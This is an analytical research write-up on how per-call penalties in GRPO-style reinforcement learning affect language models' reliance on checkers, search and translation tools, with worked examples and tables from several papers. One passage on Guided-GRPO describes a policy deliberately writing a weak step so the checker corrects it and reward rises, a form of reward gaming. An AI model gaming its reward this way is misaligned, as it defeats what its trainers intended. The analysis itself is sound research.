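Researchers have changed the normalization in several ways. The table shows how much each change lowers the advantage of an attempt with one call or flag, compared with an attempt that has none. The comparison is for a group in which half the attempts have one call or flag, with a penalty of 0.01. In the last two rows, w is the weight the designer gives the penalty after normalization.

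| Method | All right | Half right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 0.025 | 2 |
| No division | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy and cost normalized separately | 2w | 2w | 2w |
| Cost compared among right answers only | 2w | 2w for right answers, 0 for wrong | 0 |

Without the division, a flag carries the same penalty in every group, and the average update follows the break-even condition again. But a small penalty is then weak in every group. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in five runs. The correctness reward, which ranged from −3 to 3, rose as much as under their own method, GDPO, but the format reward, which was either 0 or 1, failed to converge. This result suggests that training can easily fail to optimize a small part of the reward, although a format reward is not a penalty for help.

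GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and rescales the sum over the whole batch. It reached higher correctness and format rewards than GRPO on the tool-calling task. On math problems with a length limit, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept improving under GDPO. GDPO's final accuracy on AIME, a math competition exam, was up to 6.3% higher.

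Normalizing an intervention penalty separately makes λ_pen irrelevant in every group, because penalties of 0.01 and 0.10 become the same once each is divided by its own spread. The designer has to set w instead, and the relative penalty c no longer determines when help is worthwhile. In the example with 85% unaided accuracy and perfect calls, training favors calling only if w is below about 0.2, so equal weights would discourage it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards, and that conflicting goals can still interfere with each other in the update.

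*Act Wisely* also normalizes separately, but it compares tool use only among attempts with right answers, and only if the group has at least two, so a wrong answer gets no reward for avoiding tools. This also delays most of the penalty until accuracy improves. With eight attempts per group, 19% of groups have at least two right answers at 10% accuracy, compared with 96% at 50% accuracy. As mentioned earlier, tool use was 2% with this method and 98% under standard GRPO. *Act Wisely* also removed faulty tool results and problems that did not need tools from the training data, so the normalization may not account for the whole difference. The comparison also ignores failures. If the policy is usually wrong without a tool but succeeds once, the comparison favors that lucky attempt over the more reliable ones that used a tool, and only the accuracy part of the update can offset this.

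A designer can also raise the penalty on a fixed schedule. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) combines GDPO with a weight that gradually increases the influence of one of its rewards during training. A penalty on help could be increased the same way, so that the policy learns the task before it has to limit its use of help. But a policy that isn't penalized for help early on may be asking for it 99% of the time when the penalty begins. In that case, 92% of its groups contain no unaided attempt that could benefit from the penalty.

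Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training with tools produces very few attempts without them, and therefore little evidence about which problems the model could solve alone. In their method, at least 2 of the 16 attempts at each problem run with tools forbidden in the instructions and switched off. The maximum penalty for extra calls also rises with the share of attempts that are right. Extra calls can reduce the reward for a right answer by at most 12.5% when 2 of the 16 attempts are right, and by at most 87.5% when 14 are. Wrong answers receive zero reward regardless of the number of calls, so when every attempt in a group fails, training no longer favors the ones that avoided help.

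Compared with GRPO, this method cut a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's calls on knowledge questions from 2.87 to 2.08 per question and raised its average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, from 46.8 to 51.6. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but calls did not fall (0.96 and 0.99 per problem). Even on the school-level problems of GSM8K, the trained model made about one call per problem, although the original model got 90.2% of them right with no tools. The forced attempts may have taught the model to work without tools when told to, but not to choose to do so.

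## Whether the incentive reverses as the policy improves

Chen and colleagues' policy kept calling its tool on school-level problems that the original model could mostly solve alone. Sun and colleagues argue that an intervention penalty eventually corrects this kind of habit. They call this "asymptotic autonomy", meaning that the policy becomes independent of the checker in the limit of long training. It follows from their break-even condition, under which relying on the checker is worthwhile only if the accuracy gain ΔP exceeds the relative cost c.

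Early in training, the policy is often wrong without help, so help raises its accuracy by more than the penalty c and training reinforces reliance on the checker. As the policy improves, its unaided accuracy approaches either its upper limit or the accuracy it reaches with help, and the gain from help, ΔP, approaches zero. Once ΔP falls below c, relying on the checker lowers expected reward, so training discourages it. Sun and colleagues conclude that their objective "mathematically guarantees a shift towards autonomy".

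The guarantee holds only if four things are true of the training:

- The policy's unaided accuracy rises.
- Assisted accuracy does not rise along with it, so the gap closes.
- The policy still makes some unaided attempts, which training can compare with the assisted ones.
- The charge for help does not shrink as the policy makes fewer errors.

Sun and colleagues state the first two as facts about training and do not discuss the others. The charge is the easiest to test because testing it takes only arithmetic.

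### A fixed charge and a shrinking one

Suppose a solution has T = 10 steps, all of which must be right. The policy gets each step wrong with probability ε. The checker misses 20% of errors (δ = 0.2) and never rejects a correct step, and the policy repairs every error the checker catches. In Sun and colleagues' main theorem, the probability of a fully correct solution is (1 − ε)^T without the checker and (1 − εδ)^T with it.

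Now suppose each call reduces the reward by 0.01, which is Guided-GRPO's penalty per intervention in a ten-turn attempt, and the policy calls the checker once per step. Ten calls reduce the reward by 0.10. Since a correct answer earns 0.8, this equals the reward lost when accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the expected penalty if the 0.01 applies only to errors that the checker catches.

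| Error rate per step (ε) | Correct alone (%) | Correct with checker (%) | Gain (points) | Charge for ten calls (points) | Charge for caught errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 10.7 | 66.5 | 55.7 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 34.9 | 81.7 | 46.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.017 | 84.2 | 96.7 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 90.4 | 98.0 | 7.6 | 12.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.01 |

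If the policy is penalized for calling the checker, the incentive reverses as the policy improves, as Sun and colleagues predict. At an error rate of 10%, the checker adds 47 points of accuracy for a penalty of 12.5. At 1%, it adds only 7.6 points, which is less than the penalty. The incentive reverses near an error rate of 1.7%, when the policy gets 84% of problems right alone and would get 97% right with the checker, so the policy stops relying on the checker well before it can match that accuracy alone.

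A policy that decides on each call separately switches at a slightly different point. If it checks its other nine steps, the tenth call stops increasing reward once the error rate falls below about 1.6%. If it checks none of them, a first call stops increasing reward below about 1.85%, because a repair is worth less when the rest of the solution is more likely to fail. Between these two error rates, a policy that checks every step and a policy that checks none would both lose reward by changing a single call.

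Guided-GRPO deducts reward only when the checker flags a turn. In the example, the checker catches 10 × ε × 0.8 errors per attempt on average, so the expected charge falls in proportion to the error rate. So does the gain, once errors are rare:

$$\text{gain}\approx T\varepsilon(1-\delta),\qquad \text{charge}=c\,T\varepsilon(1-\delta)$$

The gain is then about 1/c times the charge, however small ε becomes. With c = 0.0125, that is 80 times. At an error rate of 0.1%, the checker intervenes about once in 125 attempts, and having it there is still worth far more than it costs. The incentive never reverses. Interventions become rare because the policy makes fewer errors, while each correction stays as worthwhile as before. (A checker that also rejects correct steps would change this, because those rejections continue however good the policy gets.)

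One incentive in Guided-GRPO reverses as the policy improves. If repairs always succeed, a policy with a high error rate earns more reward by deliberately writing a weak step that the checker is sure to correct. In the ten-step example, once the error rate falls below about 6.7%, the reward instead favors careful work on every step. This change is useful, but a policy that works carefully and still relies on the checker to catch its errors is not autonomous in the appendix's sense.

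### Gaps that widen or stay open

The table also shows that help can become more valuable as the policy improves. When the error rate falls from 50% to 20%, unaided accuracy rises by about 11 points and assisted accuracy by about 32, so the gain from help grows from 35 points to 56. A solution with ten unreliable steps usually fails even with a checker, because some errors get past it. As the policy improves, the checker more often has only one or two errors to catch. The gain peaks at an error rate of about 20% and declines as the error rate falls further.

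The gain from calling the checker has to shrink eventually, because assisted accuracy can't exceed 100%. But a policy may stop improving long before this limit matters. If the error rate stalls at 5%, the policy gets 60% of problems right alone and 90% with the checker, so it still has an incentive to call even with a fixed penalty of 12.5 points. Designers also tend to replace problems that a model has mastered with harder ones, which raises the error rate again.

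Training with a checker can also raise assisted accuracy directly by teaching the policy to use advice. Suppose the policy makes errors on 10% of steps throughout training, but goes from repairing half of the errors the checker flags to repairing all of them. Its assisted accuracy rises from 54% to 82%, while its unaided accuracy stays at 35%. The gain from the checker more than doubles even though the policy's own reasoning has not improved.

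### Lock-in

The gap may also persist because of lock-in, the cycle in which a policy that nearly always asks for help gets too little unaided practice to stop needing it.

The slow p(1 − p) update makes it possible to estimate how little practice the policy gets. Let u be the share of attempts that the policy makes alone. When u is small and help keeps the same advantage, each update reduces u in proportion to u², which gives

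$$u(t)=\frac{u_0}{1+t/\tau}$$

Here u₀ is the starting share, t is the number of attempts so far, and τ is the number of attempts before the share first halves. The total number of unaided attempts is u₀τ ln(1 + t/τ), which grows only logarithmically with training time.

For example, suppose the policy starts by working alone on 10% of attempts, and this share halves over the first 1,000 attempts. About 69 of those are unaided, as are 240 of the first 10,000 and 460 of the first 100,000. If the policy needed 1,000 unaided attempts to close the gap, it would have to train on about 22 million attempts in total. A policy that kept working alone 10% of the time would need 10,000.

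This calculation counts assisted attempts as no practice, so it exaggerates the problem. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, for example, training with the image tool barely reduced unaided accuracy.

In Guided-GRPO, the share of unaided attempts is zero from the start. The instructions in every training attempt describe the policy as collaborating with a verifier and require it to end each turn with a question for the verifier. Each group of eight therefore has no unaided attempts to compare with aided ones, so a gradient "against reliance" can change only how the policy writes its turns, for instance by making flagged turns less likely.

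The policy gets some practice reasoning without help in each attempt, because it writes its first turn before the checker comments. That turn can hold three to six steps, which may be a large part of a short solution. When all eight attempts reach the right answer, they differ mainly in their flags, so training favors the attempts whose opening turns the checker accepted. This could well improve unaided reasoning, but it gives the policy less practice in noticing its own mistakes, because the checker reads each turn before the policy can review it.

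### What corrected attempts teach

Elsewhere in their appendix, Sun and colleagues argue against lock-in. They consider an attempt that begins with an error but could still reach the right answer with the checker's help. In ordinary GRPO, the attempt usually fails and gets a negative advantage, so the policy learns to avoid the error but not how to recover from it. With the checker, the same attempt succeeds and gets a positive advantage, so training can reinforce the recovery.

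The difference is largest on problems that are hard for the policy. With ten steps and a 30% error rate at each step, the policy solves 2.8% of problems alone, and in 80% of groups all eight attempts fail. With a checker that misses 20% of errors, it solves 54%, and almost no group fails completely. The policy can learn from correct answers that it would rarely reach alone.

What the policy learns depends on what the checker told it. In one of the paper's dialogues, the policy must choose the integral for the area between two curves. It takes the right-hand limit, 2, from a label on the graph. The checker replies that the label marks where one curve crosses the axis, and tells the policy to find where the curves meet by setting their formulas equal. The policy then changes the limit to 1.5 and chooses the correct integral. Reinforcing this exchange could teach the policy to look for intersections.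 In the dialogue about rotating a line, by contrast, the checker supplies the answer of 20°, so the policy has little to learn except to accept it.

The update reinforces both the original mistake and a repair that the policy made in reply to a comment. Learning that kind of repair may not help when nobody comments. Sun and colleagues describe the lesson as recovery and "instruction following", but instruction following is of no use to a policy working alone.

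In a Stanford course project, *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?*, Yao (2026) tested whether repairs made with feedback improve a policy that later works without it. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Yao first fine-tuned the policy, a small model called Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,000 solved examples, after which it solved 8.6% of test problems on the first attempt.

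Yao had the model revise 800 of its failed attempts under several conditions. In one, it received specific feedback, such as the value its expression produced and the target. In another, it received the same kind of feedback taken from a different failed attempt, so the content didn't fit. As a further control, it tried the problem again without seeing its earlier attempt or any feedback. The model succeeded 6.9% of the time when it started fresh, 4.75% with specific feedback, and 3.75% with mismatched feedback. With a longer message that also included the size of the error and an instruction to search for a different expression, it succeeded only 2.5% of the time.

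Yao then trained separate copies of the model on the successes from each condition and tested them without feedback.

| Training data | Successful examples | Correct on first attempt, no feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 8.6 |
| Repairs after specific feedback | 38 | 10.8 |
| Repairs after longer, targeted feedback | 20 | 11.6 |
| Repairs after mismatched feedback | 30 | 12.0 |
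| Fresh tries | 55 | 16.8 |

Repairs made with help seemed to carry over a little. But the mismatched feedback improved the model as much as the accurate feedback did, so the model probably learned from the correct solutions and not from the corrections. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to distinguish the three kinds of repair. Fresh tries had a larger advantage, although the copy trained on them also had the most examples. None of the training made the model much more likely to solve a problem within eight attempts.

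The result is a reason for caution in interpreting Guided-GRPO's improvement, but it is weak evidence about Guided-GRPO itself. A half-billion-parameter model may be too small to use feedback, and "your expression gives 31, not 24" is less instructive than a comment on which step went wrong. Even so, researchers who claim that corrections teach the policy something should compare them with extra unaided attempts.

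### The missing standalone score

Sun and colleagues tested their eight-billion-parameter policy on MathVerse, on the geometry and algebra parts of MathVista, and on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the score that the Guided-GRPO policy would have to exceed without a checker for the checker to improve its accuracy less than it improves the original model's.

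| Benchmark | Original model alone | Original model with trained checker | Ordinary GRPO, alone | Guided-GRPO with trained checker | Unaided score at which the gain would be unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.83 | 47.23 | 47.77 | 51.07 | 50.67 |
| MathVista geometry | 67.31 | 70.67 | 73.56 | 77.88 | 74.52 |
| MathVista algebra | 64.06 | 69.40 | 72.60 | 76.51 | 71.17 |
| MMMU | 62.44 | 64.22 | 67.33 | 72.11 | 70.33 |

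On MathVerse, the checker raised the original model's score by only 0.4 points, while the break-even threshold for an attempt of two or three turns is between 4 and 6 points. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the policy trained on different problems and the benchmark average includes many problems on which the checker changed nothing, so the gain from an actual correction is larger than 0.4 points. The scores therefore do not establish that help was already worth less than its penalty when training began, but they also do not fit a large early gain that shrinks as the policy improves.

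Assisted accuracy on MathVerse also rose during training, from 47.23% to 51.07%. If the Guided-GRPO policy alone is as accurate as the policy trained with ordinary GRPO, assistance now adds 3.3 points, about eight times as much as at the start. The gain would have shrunk only if the Guided-GRPO policy scored above 50.67% alone, nearly three points higher than the ordinary GRPO policy. On MathVista algebra, the same assumption implies that the gain fell from 5.3 points to 3.9.

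Only a test without the checker can distinguish between these possibilities. Sun and colleagues describe such a test and print the instructions for a model working alone. However, in the version of the paper dated 4 February 2026, they give no standalone score for the Guided-GRPO policy in any table or appendix. They credit "internalization" for the rise to 77.88% on MathVista, but the policy reached that score with the checker attached.

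The paper also omits the ordinary GRPO policy's score with a checker. The 47.77% and 51.07% results differ in both training and test conditions, so without that score we can't tell whether Guided-GRPO taught the policy to use advice or whether any well-trained policy would do as well with the same checker.

Other results show that the trained policy still depends on which model checks it. Its MathVerse score rose 2.5 points to 53.55% with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the checker, but fell to 46.93% with a copy of the policy from step 60 of training. On MMMU, Gemini lowered the score from 72.11% to 65.00%. A policy that no longer needed its checker should not gain this much from a better one or lose this much to worse advice. With an untrained checker, Guided-GRPO raised the MathVerse score from 45.69% to 49.62%, almost the same improvement as with the trained checker. The policy therefore learned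 something that does not depend on a particular checker, either better reasoning or a general ability to work with comments.

The other evidence for autonomy is the falling rate of flagged errors. Sun and colleagues show that it declines over training and ends below the rate for ordinary GRPO. But caught errors also fall in the ten-step example, from 0.8 per attempt at an error rate of 10% to 0.08 at 1%, even though the incentive never reverses. We would expect almost any successful training here to reduce flags, so we can't tell from the decline whether a policy has become independent or has simply improved.

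The instructions at test time make independence even harder to see. In training, the policy may take several steps per turn, but at test time Sun and colleagues tell it to use its first reply only to restate the problem and ask a question, to take one small step in each later reply, and to withhold its final answer until the verifier has confirmed the solution. A policy that could solve the whole problem at once would break its instructions by doing so.

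### Withdrawing help without charging for it

A designer who wants an independent policy can also remove the help directly. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization*, a method from 2026, puts the removal on a timetable. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), the policy writes its own attempts, and a teacher model indicates which next word it would have preferred. Training combines GRPO with a push towards the teacher's choices, and the weight on that push falls in a straight line to zero:

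$$w_t=\max(w_{init}-\kappa t,\;0)$$

where t is the training step and κ is the rate of decay. With a starting weight of 0.5 and a decay of 0.001 per step, the teacher would have no influence after step 500. The reason for the schedule is that strong guidance helps early on but may later restrict exploration. Since the teacher's words never enter the attempt, the policy practices alone from the start. The drawback of any timetable is that guidance ends on the same date whether or not the policy is ready.

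*More Than One Teacher* (2025) instead makes help depend on failure. The policy attempts each problem alone, and the method replaces some of its failed attempts with solutions from outside models only when correct answers are too scarce to learn from. It prefers solutions that the policy seems best able to understand. If help is triggered when all eight attempts in a group fail, a policy that is right 5% of the time receives help on about 66% of problems, and one that is right half the time receives it on about 0.4%. The policy therefore receives less help as it improves, which is the behavior Sun and colleagues want from their penalty. This doesn't depend on the policy weighing a penalty, because the policy never decides whether to get help.

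In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) turn corrections into training data and then stop giving corrections. Their method, intervention training, has four stages.

1. A four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, attempts a hard mathematics problem and fails.
2. The same model compares its attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step, and writes a single step to replace it.
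3. The researchers fine-tune the model on its own correct steps up to that point followed by the replacement. They leave out the original mistake and everything after the correction.
4. They train the model with ordinary GRPO, with no corrections, for 400 steps.

The model can write useful corrections because comparing an attempt with a known solution is easier than finding a solution. Yang and colleagues tested the corrections on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. When it continued from its own mistake, it succeeded 0.07% of the time and solved 29 problems at least once in 32 tries. Continuing from the correction raised these figures to 1.56% and 80 problems. For training, they kept 1,076 problems on which a correction had led to at least one success and discarded corrections that contained the final answer.

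One version in their comparison gets help during reinforcement learning, with the opening part of a solution added to the problem as a hint. The table gives scores on 40 problems they selected from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, along with the average over all four test sets and the reward on training problems near the end of training. No model received hints during the tests.

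| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.5 | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.9 | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Intervention training, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.9 | 28.8 |

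Hints raised the training reward by almost ten points over ordinary reinforcement learning, yet the model did worse on the tests. Yang and colleagues' published averages hide this because they include the training reward, which puts hints slightly ahead, at 28.6 against 28.3. We would expect this pattern from a policy that relies on its hints, a danger they mention for long hints in particular. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the version with hints trained on a different set of problems of similar difficulty, and some of its higher training reward may come from having hints in the prompt.

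Intervention training did best on both the training and test problems. Its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning on IMO-AnswerBench was only about two points on 40 problems, but it also led on each of the other three test sets. The fine-tuned model assigned a higher probability to the corrective steps even on the test problems, so it had done more than memorize the repairs it was trained on.

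On 235 problems, a model fine-tuned on the correct steps and the correction solved 202 at least once, but only 111 when the fine-tuning data also included the rest of the successful solution. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced exploration, since the model learns to follow one particular continuation. Guided-GRPO also reinforces corrected attempts from beginning to end, but it uses fresh attempts throughout training, which should limit this effect.

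Intervention training still relies on reference solutions from an outside source. The model's corrections led to success 1.56% of the time with these solutions and only 0.17% without them. But the training uses them only to prepare the data, and from the first step of reinforcement learning the policy has to earn its reward without them.

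## Experiments in which language models pay for each call

Most experiments that penalize a language model for each call use translators or search engines instead of checkers. They still test the break-even condition, because each call reduces the reward but improves the chance of a right answer. They are weaker evidence about a checker that reads every step without being called.

### A translator priced at a tenth of a right answer

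Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to decide when to request a translation. The policy could request up to two translations per problem from a model with 122 billion parameters. The problems came in 22 languages, which the researchers sorted by approximate number of digital speakers into six high-resource languages such as French and Japanese, twelve low-resource ones such as Hausa and Quechua, and four with even fewer speakers online, such as Ewe. The tasks included mathematics and multiple-choice questions, for which the instructions did not name the language, so the policy had to judge whether it understood the text.

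The researchers repeated the training with the same data and settings, eight attempts per problem, and five ways of charging:

- Calls are free.
- A flat fee takes 0.1 from the reward for every call, whether the answer is right or wrong.
- OTC, an earlier method, favors the attempt that needed the fewest calls.
- A group-relative charge, which the chipmaker NVIDIA had used to shorten answers, looks only at the right answers to a problem. It gives a small bonus to those with fewer calls and a deduction to those with more.
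- A gated charge works the same way, but only on problems that the policy can usually solve without a call.

A correct answer to a mathematics problem or a multiple-choice question earns a reward of 1, so the relative cost c is 0.1 under the flat fee. One call increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, and two calls do so if they raise it by more than 20. The table gives the score after training, in percent, with tool use in brackets.

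| Charge | Mathematics, high-resource | Questions, high-resource | Mathematics, low-resource | Questions, low-resource | Questions, fewest speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3 (0.7) | 82.3 (0.0) | 30.1 (7.3) | 49.3 (1.4) | 50.0 (1.0) |
| Free calls | 64.3 (87.7) | 82.3 (77.2) | 62.8 (92.7) | 76.0 (66.2) | 66.0 (63.2) |
| Flat fee | 65.7 (1.3) | 82.0 (0.3) | 51.5 (27.8) | 48.7 (1.4) | 54.5 (0.5) |
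| OTC | 66.0 (2.0) | 82.7 (0.0) | 42.2 (22.8) | 50.2 (1.5) | 58.5 (1.8) |
| Group-relative | 67.7 (0.5) | 81.3 (0.0) | 49.2 (26.8) | 51.3 (2.2) | 57.5 (1.0) |
| Gated | 65.3 (26.8) | 80.7 (19.7) | 61.2 (55.6) | 74.5 (47.5) | 64.5 (47.0) |

The paper defines use only as "tool usage (max 2 calls)". This is probably the share of the two permitted calls that the policy made, because most of the trained policies are close to 50% on translation tasks, where one call is enough. On that reading, 87.7% means about 1.75 calls per problem. An appendix instead treats the figure as the share of problems on which the policy made at least one call. Under either definition, the average number of calls per problem is at most twice the figure, which is enough to calculate the largest possible charge.

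On high-resource mathematics, the results match the threshold. When calls carried no fee, the policy made nearly as many as it could, but they did not raise its score. The flat fee cut use to 1.3% without lowering the score.

On low-resource questions, the flat fee discouraged useful calls. Free calls raised the score by almost 27 points, and a fee of 0.1 per call would have reduced the reward by at most 0.13 per question. The threshold therefore favors calling by a wide margin, yet the policy trained with the flat fee hardly ever called and scored 48.7%. Its reward after fees was also low, at about 0.48 per question, while the gated policy's behavior would have received at least 0.65 under the same flat fee.

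The score before training may be too low a baseline, since a policy might learn to answer more of these questions unaided. Jayarao and colleagues also trained a policy without a translator, which reached 54.0% after 100 steps. The gated policy scored 20 points higher than this, and the penalty for its calls would be at most 9.5 points.

The fee did less damage in the languages with the fewest speakers. In these languages, the gated policy scored ten points higher than the flat-fee policy on multiple-choice questions, but charging the flat fee for its calls would have cancelled nearly all of that gain. After charges, it would have earned 0.55 per question, against 0.54 for the flat-fee policy. A designer might regret the lost accuracy, but the flat-fee policy was close to the best its reward allowed.

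### How a fee drives out useful calls

Jayarao and colleagues attribute the drop in calls to a "cascade". A policy that can't read a question sometimes gets it right by luck. This answer then counts as the efficient one, and the charge reduces the reward for right answers that used a translation. So the policy translates less, more of its right answers are lucky, and the charge keeps discouraging translation until the policy makes almost no calls. Such luck is common on multiple-choice questions. If the policy guesses among four options, 90% of groups of eight guesses contain at least one right answer.

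This account seems incomplete. With a charge of about 0.1, a lucky guess earns only slightly more than a right answer with a translation, and three guesses in four earn nothing, so calling still has a higher expected reward than guessing. The flat fee also eliminated calls just as thoroughly, even though it does not compare right answers with one another.

The scaling of the updates may explain more. Jayarao and colleagues use GSPO, a relative of GRPO, but do not state whether they divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If they do, a tiny fee lowers a call's advantage as much as a large one would whenever all eight answers are right. Suppose the policy knows about a third of the low-resource questions and guesses at the rest, which would give roughly its 49% score. Suppose also that one attempt in eight calls the translator, and that a call raises the chance of success on the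 guessed questions from 25% to 65%. The attempt with the call then gets an advantage of −2.65 on a known question and about +0.7 on average on a guessed one. If the policy can't distinguish the two kinds of question, the average advantage of a call is about −0.4, and the policy learns to stop calling.

This would also explain why the size of the penalty made no difference. Jayarao and colleagues tried penalties from 0.05 to 0.3, and every ungated one led to the same low level of use. Under the break-even condition, the two ends of that range should have very different effects, because a useful translation on a low-resource question is worth far more than 0.05 and probably a little less than 0.3.

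How often the model calls before training seems to matter too. Under the flat fee, use rose from 7.3% to 27.8% in mathematics in the low-resource languages, but stayed at 1.4% in multiple-choice questions. The researchers also invented two languages by replacing every English word with nonsense syllables. The untrained model already used 43% of its calls on mathematics in these languages, and under the flat fee it ended at 46%. A policy that rarely calls gets only weak updates towards calling, so a fee can outweigh them. But lucky guesses are also rare in mathematics, so the cascade would produce the same difference.

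### Charging only after unaided success

The gate applies the group-relative charge only if at least six of the eight attempts were right without a call. A policy that guesses among four options meets this condition in 0.4% of groups of eight unaided attempts, and a policy that is right 90% of the time meets it in 96%. The charge therefore falls mostly on problems the policy can already solve, without anyone having to specify which languages are hard.

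The gated policy recovered nearly all of the performance lost under the fees. On low-resource questions, it scored 74.5%, against 76.0% with free calls, and used 47.5% of its calls instead of 66.2%. It scored 26 points higher than the flat-fee policy, a gap far too large to be chance on 600 questions. The differences of a point or two on high-resource tasks are well within the noise. Jayarao and colleagues report that, across all tasks, the gate kept the full reward of free calling at 66% of the cost.

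The gated policy also worked in nine languages absent from training, so it had evidently learned something more general than a list of languages to translate. On questions in the low-resource languages among the nine, such as Igbo and Maori, it scored 73.7%, against 43.0% for the untrained model and 44.7% with the flat fee.

A looser gate, which applied the penalty after four unaided successes, worked less well. Use on low-resource mathematics was 38%, compared with 58% under the stricter gate at the same point in training. But under the stricter gate, the policy still made about a quarter of its calls on high-resource mathematics, where they did not help.

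The gate needs six call-free attempts in a group of eight, and a policy that calls on 90% of its attempts would produce about one such group in 43,000. The gate would therefore do almost nothing for a model that already translates everything. These results don't show that limitation because the model began by almost never calling, so the gate could stop a habit from forming in the languages the model knew. For a model that already calls habitually, a designer would have to force some unaided attempts, as Chen and colleagues do.

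### Measuring against the fewest calls that worked

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced OTC in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. They assume that each combination of model and question has a minimum number of calls needed for a right answer. Nobody knows this number in advance, so the GRPO version of OTC uses the fewest calls in any right answer so far, and lowers that number whenever the policy finds a right answer with fewer calls.

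The reward for correctness is then multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of calls m, the record n and a constant L, which Wang and colleagues set to the largest number of calls allowed. After simplification, the factor is

$$r_{tool}=\begin{cases}\cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m+L}\right) & \text{if } n=0\\[2ex] \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n\ge 1\end{cases}$$

With a limit of four calls, a right answer earns the following rewards.

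| Calls made | Record is 0 calls | Record is 1 call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A wrong answer earns no reward, regardless of the number of calls, so whether a call is worthwhile depends on the ratio of the success rates with and without it rather than the difference. If the record is zero calls, one call raises the expected reward when 0.87 × P_help > P_alone, which means it must multiply the chance of success by more than about 1.15. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 2% of the time alone and 10% of the time with a call. A fixed penalty of 0.1 would outweigh the 8-point gain, but under OTC the call raises the expected reward from 0.02 to 0.087. If the helper is always right, a call raises the expected reward only when the policy would be right less than 87% of the time alone.

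Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards. They report in a footnote that the model then received a higher reward for making fewer calls even when it didn't get the answer right, so they multiply the two rewards instead.

Their results depend on the model and the training algorithm. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with PPO cut its searches from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, while its accuracy barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%). A three-billion-parameter model cut its searches from 1.74 to 1.01, but its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. PPO samples only one attempt per question in each update, so this version of OTC has no record to compare with and penalizes every call, including the first. With GRPO, the smaller model also ended at about one search per question, but its accuracy rose by four points.

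A policy that averages one search per question could be searching once every time, so the average does not show that it has learned when to search. The larger GRPO-trained model gives better evidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it averaged 0.43 searches per question, so it answered many questions from memory, and it scored 59.7%. The same model trained without the search penalty averaged 1.70 searches and scored 57.8%.

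For mathematics with a code interpreter, the published scores are too coarse to support firm conclusions. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The OTC penalty halved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's calls and lowered its score from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. Fang and Sun cite this loss in favor of their method, which penalizes calls mainly on easy problems and scored 6.6 points above its baseline with 44.4% fewer calls. That gain is two problems, and they allowed their model one call per problem, while the OTC runs allowed three.

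*CARE-PO* (2026) points out a weakness in using the policy's own record as the standard, which is that the record drifts with the policy. If every right answer so far has used two searches, two searches carry no penalty, even if the policy could have managed with none. But a lucky guess made without searching sets the record to zero, and every later right answer that uses a search then gets a smaller reward.

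Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, use the same kind of record with a gentler charge. Half the reward depends on how well the answer matches the reference. The other half is available only for answers that match closely, and it shrinks with each call beyond the record:

$$\text{Tool}=e^{-0.75\,\max(0,\;m-n)}$$

A perfect answer earns a reward of 1.00 if it matches the record for fewest calls, 0.74 with one extra call and 0.61 with two, but never less than 0.50. An answer that misses the standard earns less than 0.40. The policy therefore never gains by giving up a right answer to save calls, although it may still risk an attempt without calls that is less likely to succeed.

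The method also gives the policy written advice. Every five training steps, a language model compares good and bad attempts and notes what worked. The trainer adds these notes and a successful example to the prompt. The trained policy made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an earlier method that rewards only the outcome, at similar accuracy.

The penalty for each call would not have achieved this alone. Lan and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

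| Version | F1 score | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither charge nor advice | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| Charge only | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| Advice and example only | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| Both | 54.1 | 1.62 |

Without the advice, the penalty halved the number of searches and lowered the F1 score by two points. With the advice, the penalty reduced searches by about a fifth and the score hardly changed. The policy seems to have learned from the advice which searches to keep, which it can't learn from a penalty on the total number of calls.

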